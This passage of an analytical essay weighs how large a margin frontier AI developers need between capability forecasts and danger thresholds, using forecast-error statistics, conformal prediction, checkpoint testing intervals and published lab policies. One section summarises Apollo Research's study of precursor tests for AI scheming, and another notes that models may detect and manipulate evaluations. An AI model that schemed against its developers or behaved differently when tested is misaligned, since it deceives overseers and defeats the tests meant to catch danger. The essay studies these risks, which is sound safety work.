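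A margin of 13.6 points equaled a year of progress on Anthropic's trend up to Claude Opus 4.6. At the more recent pace of about 29 points a year, which dprkay read from METR's graph, it equals less than six months. The developer must also measure the margin from the forecast for the finished model. If a run adds 7 points (about three months of progress at the recent pace) to the developer's best existing model, the threshold has to be more than 20 points above that model.

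### When no forecast is precise enough

Better forecasting reduces s but does nothing to t. With a threshold uncertainty of 4 points, a developer with perfect forecasts would still need a margin of 2.33 × 4, or 9.3 points, for a 1% chance. Rearranging the formula gives the largest spread a developer can tolerate at a distance d:

s ≤ √((d − b)²/z² − t²)

With no bias, a distance of 15 points allows a spread of about 5, a distance of 12 allows 3.3, and a distance of 10 allows only 1.6. At 9 points the quantity under the square root is negative, so no forecast can justify continuing unless the developer locates the threshold more precisely.

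Locating the threshold more precisely can also reduce the required margin more than improving the forecast does. With a forecast spread of s = 3, a threshold uncertainty of t = 4 and no bias, halving s reduces the margin from 11.6 points to 9.9, while halving t reduces it to 8.4.

Research on automated AI development shows how large that uncertainty can be. Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work around ten times as fast to double overall progress, while Anthropic estimated in the spring of 2026 that they would have to work about forty times as fast. A company whose researchers worked twelve times as fast would be over the threshold on Cotra's estimate and far below it on Anthropic's. Danger may also begin before the point that a company has chosen to watch. In May, METR objected that Anthropic's argument about automated research had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration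 earlier.

The formula also assumes that the two kinds of error are unrelated, which may make the margin too small. Suppose a developer adds a large amount of biology data to a model's training. The model might beat its general forecast, and it might also become dangerous at a lower overall score than earlier models, because more of its ability is in biology. Both errors would then reduce the distance to the dangerous score. In the worst case the spreads add directly, to 7 points instead of 5, and the margin in the worked example rises from 13.6 points to 18.3.

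### Steady bias, rare jumps and changes of trend

A steady bias is the easiest error to handle. If a developer's models always come out about 2 points stronger than forecast, the developer can add 2 points to the next forecast. The corrected forecast is 2 points closer to the threshold, so the developer doesn't gain any margin, but it no longer has to guess the size of the error.

Rare jumps in capability raise the required margin more than their frequency suggests. Suppose that nine in ten forecasts are correct on average and one in ten is 6 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points in each group. Keeping the chance of crossing a known threshold to 1% then requires a margin of about 9.9 points, compared with 7.0 without the second group. A developer that kept the 7.0-point margin would face a chance of about 4.6%, mostly from the second group.

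The margin is still too small if the developer calculates it from the average and spread of all the errors together. In this example the average is 0.6 points and the spread is 3.5, so the formula gives a margin of 8.7 points. That leaves an actual chance of nearly 2%, about twice what the developer intended, because the formula assumes a bell curve and the combined errors have a heavier upper tail. The developer might also have no evidence that jumps happen. If one forecast in ten belongs to the second group, a record of eight forecasts has a 43% chance of containing none from that group.

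A change of trend is worse, because the error grows with time. If a forecaster extended Anthropic's old trend of 13.6 points a year while its models were improving by 29 points a year, the forecast would be 7.7 points too low after six months and 15.4 points too low after a year. In the worked example, which allowed for an average error of only 2 points, the 13.6-point margin would leave a 12% chance of crossing after six months and a 64% chance after a year. A developer that forecasts from small runs of its newest method should do much better, but it still has to predict what reinforcement learning will add.

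Forecasters can't estimate the size of such a change from the record that preceded it. Lifland and colleagues, whose group wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, called the acceleration METR reported "very unexpected". If METR is right, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. The most bullish member of the group had given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, every member thought such an AI was likely to arrive in 2027.

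Even after a surprising result, it takes time to learn whether it was a jump or a new trend. When Anthropic analysed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its estimate of how much progress had sped up depended on where it placed the break in the trend. The estimate was a factor of 1.86 if the faster pace had begun with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it had begun one release later, with Opus 4.6. A single jump, rather than a new trend, could have produced both figures.

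Growth can also accelerate without the change being obvious on a chart. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd shows that the combined revenue of leading AI companies seems to follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Yet it grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. One reason for the acceleration was that Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI, had become a larger share of the total. Revenue is not capability, but a capability index could accelerate in the same way if a fast-improving part of training, such as reinforcement learning, came to account for more of the gain.

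The pace may change again. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. If a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its old record no longer applies, and can't say how large the error would then be, no margin calculated from that record can bring the chance of crossing down to 1%.

### What a short record of forecasts can support

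A developer can avoid assuming a bell curve by relying only on the order of its past errors. The assumption it needs instead is exchangeability, which means that the errors would be just as likely to occur in any other order. Kuchibhotla (2020), in *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests*, shows that under this assumption the newest error is equally likely to take any rank, from smallest to largest. The chance that it exceeds all n earlier errors is therefore

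1/(n + 1)

A developer that has made eight forecasts and sets its margin at its largest past underprediction has a one in nine chance, or 11%, of underpredicting by more than that next time, even if it knows the threshold exactly. To claim a 1% chance this way it would need 99 past forecasts, and to claim 0.1% it would need 999, but leading developers do not train that many frontier models.

Conformal prediction, a general method for giving forecasts a range, relies on the same fact. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), the range includes every possible value if the record is too short for the requested level of confidence. A developer with eight past errors that wanted a margin with at most a 1% chance of being exceeded would therefore get an infinite one. To get a finite margin from so few errors, the developer would have to assume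 something about the shape of their distribution.

The 11% is also an average over all the records a developer might have had. If a developer's eight forecasts happened to go well, its largest error will be small, and the next error will be more likely to exceed it. If the errors are independent, there is about a one in six chance that the true figure for a particular record of eight is above 20%.

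A developer that assumes forecast errors follow a bell curve needs fewer forecasts to support a claim that large errors are rare. It also needs a wider margin, because eight errors give only a rough estimate of the average and spread. If the spread calculated from eight past forecasts is 3 points, the standard correction raises the margin from 7.0 to 9.5 points for a 1% chance of a larger error, and from 9.3 to 15.2 points for a 0.1% chance. These figures depend on the shape of the far tail, which eight forecasts are too few to determine.

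Exchangeability is doubtful for AI models because methods change, so the newest forecast error may not resemble earlier ones. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) address gradual drift by giving recent cases more weight. This makes the record more relevant but reduces its effective size, and a developer with eight forecasts already has little data.

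*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) gives a formula for how much drift can cost. In its method, the score for each case can depend on earlier cases but not later ones, much as a developer forecasts each model from the ones before it. If the developer aims for an error rate of α, the chance that the next result falls within the range is at least

1 − 2α − 2D

D is the average difference between the distribution of each past error and the distribution of the next one. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. With α at 1% and no drift, the guarantee is 98%. If past errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the next error comes from the same curve shifted 1 point higher, D is about 0.13 and the guarantee falls to about 72%.

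Such a small shift would usually do much less damage. With a bell curve and a 7-point margin, the chance of crossing would rise only from 1% to 2.3%. The guarantee falls so far because it covers the worst case, in which the change affects exactly the results the developer cares about. A sudden improvement in a dangerous skill would be close to that case.

### Reported errors beside the remaining distance

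The published forecasts from small runs missed ordinary tests by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times the average miss. Keeping the chance of crossing the threshold to 1% therefore requires a margin of about 6 points if the average miss is 2 points, and about 12 points if it is 4. Both margins also assume an unbiased forecast, a known threshold near the middle of the test's scale, and no surprise from post-training.

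Margins of 6 to 12 points would be achievable if danger thresholds were scores on such tests and models were well below them. For most dangerous capabilities, neither is the case at the leading companies.

**Biological and chemical weapons.** Anthropic and OpenAI already treat their models as over the novice threshold, so no forecast can show that a stronger model from either company will be below it. They can continue training because they have adopted safeguards intended for models over that threshold. For the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, there is no public scale, so t is too large or too poorly known to use in the formula. A forecast of a general index or a multiple-choice biology score can't justify continuing the run with respect to this higher threshold.

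**Cyberattacks.** OpenAI thinks Astra may already be Critical, and a forecast for its successor would have to start from there. Google DeepMind had a little more margin in late 2025, but forecast errors in this domain have been large. The trend forecast for Cybench was 16 points too low, and Mythos Preview arrived seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. A company relying on that trend would need more than seven months of progress between its forecast and the threshold to allow for another error of that size. Google DeepMind may have better internal forecasts, but it would have to show that they had been accurate for multi-step attacks.

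Anthropic has declared that it meets its AI research threshold, so a forecast of its next model can't put the company back below it. Even before the declaration, it had little room. If METR's 95% interval for the pace, 1.5 to 2.8, represents a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was roughly a 40% chance that the pace had already passed the threshold of 2. For that chance to be at most 1% with the same uncertainty, the central estimate would have had to be about 1.3 or lower, instead of 1.9.

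Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. A company that shared this view would have thought its margin was just large enough. Later estimates were at least 1.5 in one Anthropic system card, about 1.7 in another, and 1.9 from METR. The forecast error was several times the margin that remained at the end.

Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public statement that the factor was not yet 2. The wording matters for decisions about safeguards, because a company that says it is below 2 can continue as before, while one that says it is at roughly 2 has to prepare as though it had passed 2.

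There appears to be more room before AI can replace Anthropic's whole research staff. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". This finding covers only current AI and doesn't quantify the remaining margin, so it can't be compared directly with a forecast error.

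Time horizons are the closest thing to a scale for this margin, but the estimates are imprecise. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide enough to include its estimate for GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier. The newsletter Understanding AI puts GPT-5.2's time horizon at half that of Opus 4.6. For there to be only a 1% chance that Opus 4.6 had already crossed a threshold, the threshold would have to be above the interval's upper end of 66 hours, and more than five times the central estimate. The developer would have to add any allowance for further training to that.

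OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research, set at about five times the 2024 pace of progress, is the threshold most likely to be farther away than the forecast error. If OpenAI measured its own pace and published the uncertainty, a forecast covering a few weeks might support continuing a run as far as that threshold is concerned. A forecast covering a year would be much less convincing while the pace is changing.

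Developers of weaker models may not have to locate the threshold. Suppose another company has thoroughly tested a model scoring 150 and found it below the threshold for cyberattacks. A developer expects its own model, trained by a similar method on similar data, to score 135. If the same threshold applies to both models, it must be above 150, so the distance is at least 15 points, which exceeds the 13.6 points in the worked example. The argument fails if the weaker model is unusually good at hacking for its overall score, so the developer also needs a forecast for hacking. For a routine run of this kind, an ordinary forecast with an error of a few points can be good enough.

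### How the answer changes with the cost of a pause

The table uses the same assumptions as before, with an average error of 2 points, a forecast spread of 3 and a threshold uncertainty of 4.

| Permitted chance of crossing (C/L) | Required margin in AECI points | At 13.6 points a year | At 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.4 | 7.4 months | 3.5 months |
| 1% | 13.6 | 12.0 months | 5.6 months |
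| 0.1% | 17.5 | 15.4 months | 7.2 months |
| 0.01% | 20.6 | 18.2 months | 8.5 months |

If a capability is dangerous only once customers can use it, L may be little more than the cost of a delayed launch, provided the developer will test the finished model and act on the result. C/L is then large. When C/L is 50%, z is zero, and the margin need only cover the average error of 2 points. If L is smaller than C, the developer should continue whatever the forecast. For theft of the weights, or harm the model could do inside the company, L may be hundreds or thousands of times C, so the lower rows of the table apply.

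None of these margins would be large enough for a developer that forecast capabilities from pretraining loss alone. OpenAI's o3 scored about 21 points higher than its loss implied, which exceeds even the margin for a 0.01% chance.

C/L also depends on who calculates it, because the developer bears most of the cost of a pause while the public would suffer most of the loss. If the true ratio is 0.1% but a company counts only a hundredth of the loss as its own, it will accept a 10% chance of crossing. Its margin will be 8.4 points when it should be 17.5.

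A common objection is that stopping has costs too. A pause delays useful products and medical research, and a less careful competitor may take the lead, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment to pause. The rule can take account of all this. Delayed benefits increase C. If C is ten times as large as the developer first thought, the permitted chance rises from 1% to 10%, and the margin falls from 13.6 points to 8.4. Competitors reduce the share of the loss that a pause would prevent. If that share is r, the rule becomes

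p < C/(r × L)

If a pause would prevent only half the loss, the permitted chance doubles to 2% and the margin falls by just over a point, to 12.3. So the objection can make the required margin considerably smaller, but it can't help a developer whose model is already at the threshold. If a pause would prevent almost none of the loss, the developer has a good reason to continue whatever the forecast, because pausing would be useless.

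A developer could also take precautions other than pausing. If stronger monitoring and isolation would prevent the same harm at a tenth of the cost of a pause, C should be the cost of those safeguards. The acceptable risk of continuing without them then falls from 1% to 0.1%. The developer would therefore need to act earlier, installing the safeguards when its forecast comes within 17.5 points of the threshold, but it could keep training.

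The other main objection is that nobody can quantify L. Raman and colleagues share some of this doubt but still want developers to attempt an estimate and supplement it with qualitative judgement. They ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. One approach they discuss rates harm on a logarithmic scale, so developers need to estimate it only to the nearest factor of ten or so.

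An estimate that rough may be enough, because the margin changes slowly with L. In the table, making L a hundred times larger raises the margin from 13.6 points to 20.6. Doubling the uncertainty in the threshold instead, from 4 points to 8, raises it to 21.9. By this measure, not knowing whether L is $10 billion or $1 trillion is a smaller problem for a developer than not knowing where its threshold is.

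A developer that refuses to estimate L still implies a limit on it by choosing to continue. If the chance of crossing is 40%, the rule supports continuing only if an unprepared crossing would do less than two and a half times as much harm as a pause. Few people would accept that figure for the theft of a model that could attack critical infrastructure. But if L includes the possible death of everyone, C/L may be so close to zero that the rule forbids almost any activity that could conceivably lead to disaster. Somebody then has to set the permitted chance directly.

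A very small permitted chance is also hard to support with evidence. The 20.6-point margin for a 0.01% chance assumes that forecast errors still follow a bell curve more than three and a half standard deviations from its centre. Without that assumption, a developer would need 9,999 earlier forecasts to support that chance from past errors alone.

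## Testing during the run so that the forecast can be shorter

A developer that can't forecast the finished model's capabilities precisely enough can test checkpoints during training. Each forecast then has to cover only the period until the next test. If a checkpoint is well below the danger threshold in March and the next test is in April, the developer needs to know only whether the model could cross the threshold in between.

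The developer can keep training from one test to the next if

distance at this test ≥ growth until the next result + allowance for test error + allowance for forecast error

The developer has to count growth until the next result arrives, because training usually continues while staff run the tests and analyse the results. Test error is the gap between the ability a test measures and the checkpoint's actual ability. Forecast error is now only the error in predicting growth over one interval. As with any margin, the developer also has to allow for not knowing exactly where the threshold is.

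### How much a model can improve between tests

If a developer tests every three months, the growth term is 3.4 AECI points at Anthropic's old pace of 13.6 points a year, and 7.25 points at the recent pace of about 29. The table combines the errors for a developer that accepts a 1% chance of crossing the threshold. It assumes a spread of 2 points for the checkpoint measurement, 4 points for the threshold's location, and a third of the expected growth for the growth forecast.

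| Interval between results | Growth at 13.6 points a year | Distance needed | Growth at 29 points a year | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.8 | 18.5 | 14.5 | 29.8 |
| 3 months | 3.4 | 14.1 | 7.25 | 19.1 |
| 1 month | 1.1 | 11.6 | 2.4 | 13.0 |

At the faster pace, a developer that gets results every month instead of every six months needs less than half the distance to continue. But even with constant testing, it would still need 10.4 points, because testing more often doesn't help locate the threshold or correct a test that always scores models too low.

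Both paces are averages over successive models, and a single run can improve much faster for a few weeks. The pace can also change between tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 had revised that to every 4.7 months. In three months, the length would grow by 30% at the first rate and 56% at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. A three-month forecast is easier than a one-year forecast, but it still depends on knowing the current trend.

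### Anthropic's intervals and sixfold buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy required a test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including in the middle of a run, and also every three months. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It was necessary because the company tracked effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set, which don't reflect what reinforcement learning adds.

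The sixfold buffer was meant to leave room for the fourfold interval between tests. Staff would set the tests to give a warning when the model had a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If the warning point is 1 and the danger threshold is 6, a model just short of 1 at one test could reach almost 4 by the next. That test would give the warning, and training could continue while staff finished testing, because the model could grow by another 50% before reaching 6. If the buffer had been only fourfold, a model could have reached the threshold just as the test began.

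How long the spare 50% lasts depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's current policy gives an example of the pace doubling, in which effective compute grows 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. Growth of 50% takes more than nine weeks at the slower rate and less than five at the faster one. Version 2.2 of the policy said that testing and the decision based on it should ideally take about a month, which would use up nearly all the time available at the faster rate.

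The fourfold rule also requires few tests within a single run. If a 120-day run uses constant computing power, it reaches a quarter of its total computation on day 30. A developer that tested the model then would not have to test it again under this rule until the run ended, although the three-month rule would require a slightly earlier test if its clock had started before day 30. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that more dangerous models might need a test after every twofold rise in computation, which would add a test on day 60 of the same run.

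Nobody could easily check that the buffer was really sixfold. To test for autonomy, Anthropic planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and to treat passing half the tasks as a warning. These rules are cautious, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of tries has about an even chance of passing a task. But passing half the tasks has no known relation to a sixfold gap in effective compute, and Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure a year later.

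In October 2024 Anthropic also lengthened the calendar interval to six months, while keeping the fourfold rule. The last tests under the old policy had finished three days late, and Anthropic said the extra days had made them better. At the rate of progress then, the longer interval allowed an extra 3.4 points of growth, which was a reasonable tradeoff for more thorough tests. At 29 points a year it allows an extra 7.25, so an interval fixed in calendar time gives less protection as progress speeds up.

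The current policy, version 3.4, no longer includes either rule. It has no test triggered by effective compute and no numerical buffer. Anthropic's risk reports are due every three to six months and cover its released models and those internal models that it judges significantly riskier than earlier ones in certain ways. Between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, but this deadline doesn't limit how long it can take to notice the danger. Anthropic's staff may still test checkpoints often, but outsiders can no longer work out the longest time a model could train between tests.

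### Forecasting the computation that a threshold allows

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template that developers can adapt into their own policy. It combines regular tests with a forecast of how much computation a model would need to exceed a threshold. A developer whose models are well behind the leaders starts with cheap tests and sets limits well below the scores of human experts. One suggested test is BioLP-Bench, which covers biology laboratory protocols. The average expert scores 38.4% on it and GPT-4o scored 20%, but METR leaves the limit blank for the developer to fill in.

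It is useful to forecast how much computation a model will have used when it reaches a limit, because the developer controls how much computation it uses. Suppose a model scores 37% on a warning test, the limit is 55%, and the fitted curve reaches 55% at ten times the present computation. If the curve's later scores are 4 points too low, the model will reach the limit at about six times the present computation. The developer could plan its next test at three times the present computation, which leaves room for an error of that size.

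Once a model exceeds any of the limits that are easy to test, the developer must follow stricter rules. Before scaling up further, it must write a safety case stating how much more training would be safe. An outside organisation must approve the case, and the developer must stop training at the approved amount. The developer repeats the full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or at least every six months to catch improvements in post-training.

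Outside approval is clearly better than letting a company judge its own forecast. But METR cautions that the stricter rules may not be adequate for companies building the most advanced models. A limit on computation also works poorly for a model that gains much of its ability from a new reinforcement learning method, because the earlier runs behind the curve didn't use that method.

### Unfinished models score lower than finished ones

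Even a perfect test of a checkpoint can understate what the finished model will do, because the checkpoint hasn't had all its training. Some of the difference is capability the model will gain as it learns more. The rest comes from post-training that would make its existing knowledge usable, such as practice at following instructions and using tools.

AISI used simulated company networks to test an internal checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview and the later version that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. One network, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the checkpoint completed this attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The checkpoint never completed the other network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. AISI later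 reported that the April version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts, chance alone would give the later version a lead as large as 6 to 3 more than one time in ten, even if the two versions were equally able. Ten failures in a row on "Cooling Tower" are also compatible with a true success rate of about 26%. But other tests also suggest that the later version was more able. Epoch AI found that the launch version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead of the trend. The difference between the two versions was therefore roughly four months of progress, though the wide interval makes that figure very uncertain.

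This comparison shows that a test of a checkpoint can go out of date before the model launches. A developer that had approved the final weeks of training because the checkpoint could not complete "Cooling Tower" would have been wrong about the model it released. But we can't tell from this one comparison how much training separated the two versions, or how much other checkpoints understate their finished models.

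The remedy is to give a copy of the checkpoint some post-training before testing it. Anthropic committed to this in 2023, and wrote that it might eventually put mid-run checkpoints through the full process. It warned that the later stages of fine-tuning could be slow or expensive, and that performance might not rise in proportion to computation in the middle of a run. Both problems are harder now that reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's ability. A small amount of reinforcement learning on the copy may miss most of the eventual gain, while the full amount could cost as much as the training the developer is deciding whether to do. A cheaper approach is to measure the usual gap between checkpoints and finished versions of earlier models, then add it to each new checkpoint's result, but this works only while the post-training method stays roughly the same.

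### Weak elicitation

Even a finished model can score far below its real ability if testers don't try hard enough to draw it out. When Anthropic reviewed its first year of tests, it found that some had left out basic methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, but any competent attacker would know these methods and try them.

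Test results also depend on how much text a model may produce. In its regular cybersecurity tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens, so its 22 steps at that budget were not the most it could do.

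AISI keeps the low limit so that it can compare models from different years. Without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. A developer testing checkpoints has the same conflict. It needs a fixed setup to measure growth from one test to the next, and the strongest possible setup to measure the distance to the threshold. If it uses only the fixed setup, it may misjudge how close the model is to the threshold. If it improves the setup between tests without rerunning the old one, it can't tell whether a higher score comes from the model or the new setup. Running both is safest, but it takes more resources and makes frequent testing harder.

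### Warning tests that don't warn

A model may score zero on a test of a dangerous ability until it is close to the threshold, so developers also use easier tests of skills that it should acquire earlier. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checks whether one set of these tests would have warned that models were close to being able to scheme, which means secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the developers or users want.

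By May 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had built warning tests for two skills. The first was reasoning about oneself. In one test, a model must write an email containing a particular word, but a filter scrambles that word in everything the model writes, so the model has to notice the filter and turn it off. The second skill was keeping track of what someone else knows, such as when a model must order supplies for a surprise party without letting the user find out about it. That December, Apollo published tests of scheming itself, in which a model discovers that its goal conflicts with its developers' goals and has an opportunity to act deceptively.

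Apollo then gave both sets to 22 models, running each test 100 times per model at three levels of difficulty, with more hints at the easier levels. It looked for pairs of cut-offs for which no model below the cut-off on the warning tests scored highly on the scheming tests. Some pairs missed few models, but often only because the cut-offs made this almost trivially true. The warning tests' predictive power was low to medium, depending on the analysis. The easy warning tests were somewhat useful, while the hard ones were useless or misleading. Apollo judged this "clearly insufficient" for high-stakes decisions.

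The hard versions failed because they often depended on a single odd insight, such as the model suspecting that something had altered its own output. Very capable models missed it and scored zero, so a test meant to come before scheming was in some respects harder than the scheming tests. Other warning tests could have the same problem.

Apollo calls its study a small piece of evidence and less rigorous than a full paper. There is also reason to expect better results for biology or cyberattacks, because the scheming tests partly measured whether a model was inclined to deceive, which doesn't depend on skill alone. Scores on the warning tests had a correlation of 0.82 with general ability, compared with 0.41 for scores on the scheming tests. A warning test for hacking only has to predict another skill, which is easier. Even so, a developer should check its warning tests against past models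 before relying on them, and use a direct test wherever the model can score above zero.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic acknowledges that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

### How insensitive tests lead to late detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, put these failures into a simple mathematical model. They place danger on a single scale and call the AI system's true level yₜ. Testers run tests for different levels and take the highest level they detect as their estimate, ŷ. The sensitivity r(u) is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u. The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level ŷ is then

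F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to yₜ

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance that testers still haven't detected a crossing when the system is x units past the threshold is e^(−kx). Take a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. With a sensitivity of 2, the estimate is about half a unit too low on average, and testers detect the crossing about half a unit late. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the estimate is nearly 2 units too low, detection comes 1.5 units late, and testers have just under a 10% chance of never detecting the crossing.

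The results are much worse if good tests run out near the threshold. If the sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, for example, the weaker testers have a 40% chance of missing the crossing completely, and the stronger ones about 10%. If the threshold is in the poorly tested region, the chance rises above 80% for both, however good their tests were at lower levels. Concentrating all the good tests above level 6 doesn't solve the problem either, because the testers then have little idea how dangerous the system is until it is already past the threshold.

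These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured the sensitivity of real tests in this way. The estimate also always errs low because Bova and colleagues assume tests never give false alarms. Real tests sometimes do, for instance when a model has seen the answers in training. But the example of tests running out is realistic. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, even with the token limit. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models could automate a junior researcher's work.

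In Bova and colleagues' model, repeating the same tests at a level the system has already reached gives no new information, so running insensitive tests twice as often helps little. This supports Anthropic's reason for lengthening its testing interval in 2024, although a company could also hire more staff to test both often and thoroughly.

Late detection may have happened in practice with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. METR thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July 2026. If they had, nearly four months passed before the declaration in November, enough time for AECI scores to rise by more than 9 points at the recent pace.

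### Results that should prompt an early test or a pause

Bova and colleagues write that testing can also fail if staff facing a deadline dismiss a warning as a false alarm. A developer can make this harder by writing down, before the run, the score range it expects for each checkpoint. If a checkpoint scores above its range, the forecast for that interval was wrong, and the developer should run the next full test sooner.

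The more tests a developer runs, the wider each forecast range needs to be. With 80% ranges, one result in ten should land above its range by chance. Across 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one such false alarm is 88%, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. If the developer sets each upper limit so that only one result in 200 should exceed it by chance, that probability falls to about 10%. Real test scores tend to rise together, so several results above their ranges at once are a stronger warning than one.

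Other signs also justify an early test:

- The pretraining loss falls well below its forecast.
- The model gets close to full marks on a warning test, which can then no longer register further growth.
- A larger token budget or better tools raise the score sharply, which suggests that earlier tests understated the model.
- Staff change the data or the reinforcement learning method partway through, so that the forecast for the interval no longer describes the run.

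Whether training can continue during the early test depends on how far the model is below the threshold. Suppose a developer using the same error assumptions as in the table expected a checkpoint to gain 3 points in a month, and it gained 9. The checkpoint is now 15 points below the threshold, and the next result will take another month. If the model gains 3 points in that month, the developer needs a margin of about 13.7 points and could continue. If it gains another 9, the developer needs about 21.5 and could not. The developer should pause until it knows which rate to expect.

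Anthropic's 2023 policy required staff to pause training after a warning if the stronger safeguards were not ready, and to study whether the test had been too cautious. If the model had already passed the danger threshold, they had to lock down access to the weights immediately, and senior staff would consider deleting them. METR's template gives a developer four weeks from the start of an assessment to confirm that its security is good enough for the model, and requires a halt if the developer can't. Four weeks of growth at the recent pace is about 2.2 points, so a developer should keep training during that time only if its model is at least that far below the threshold after allowing for its errors.
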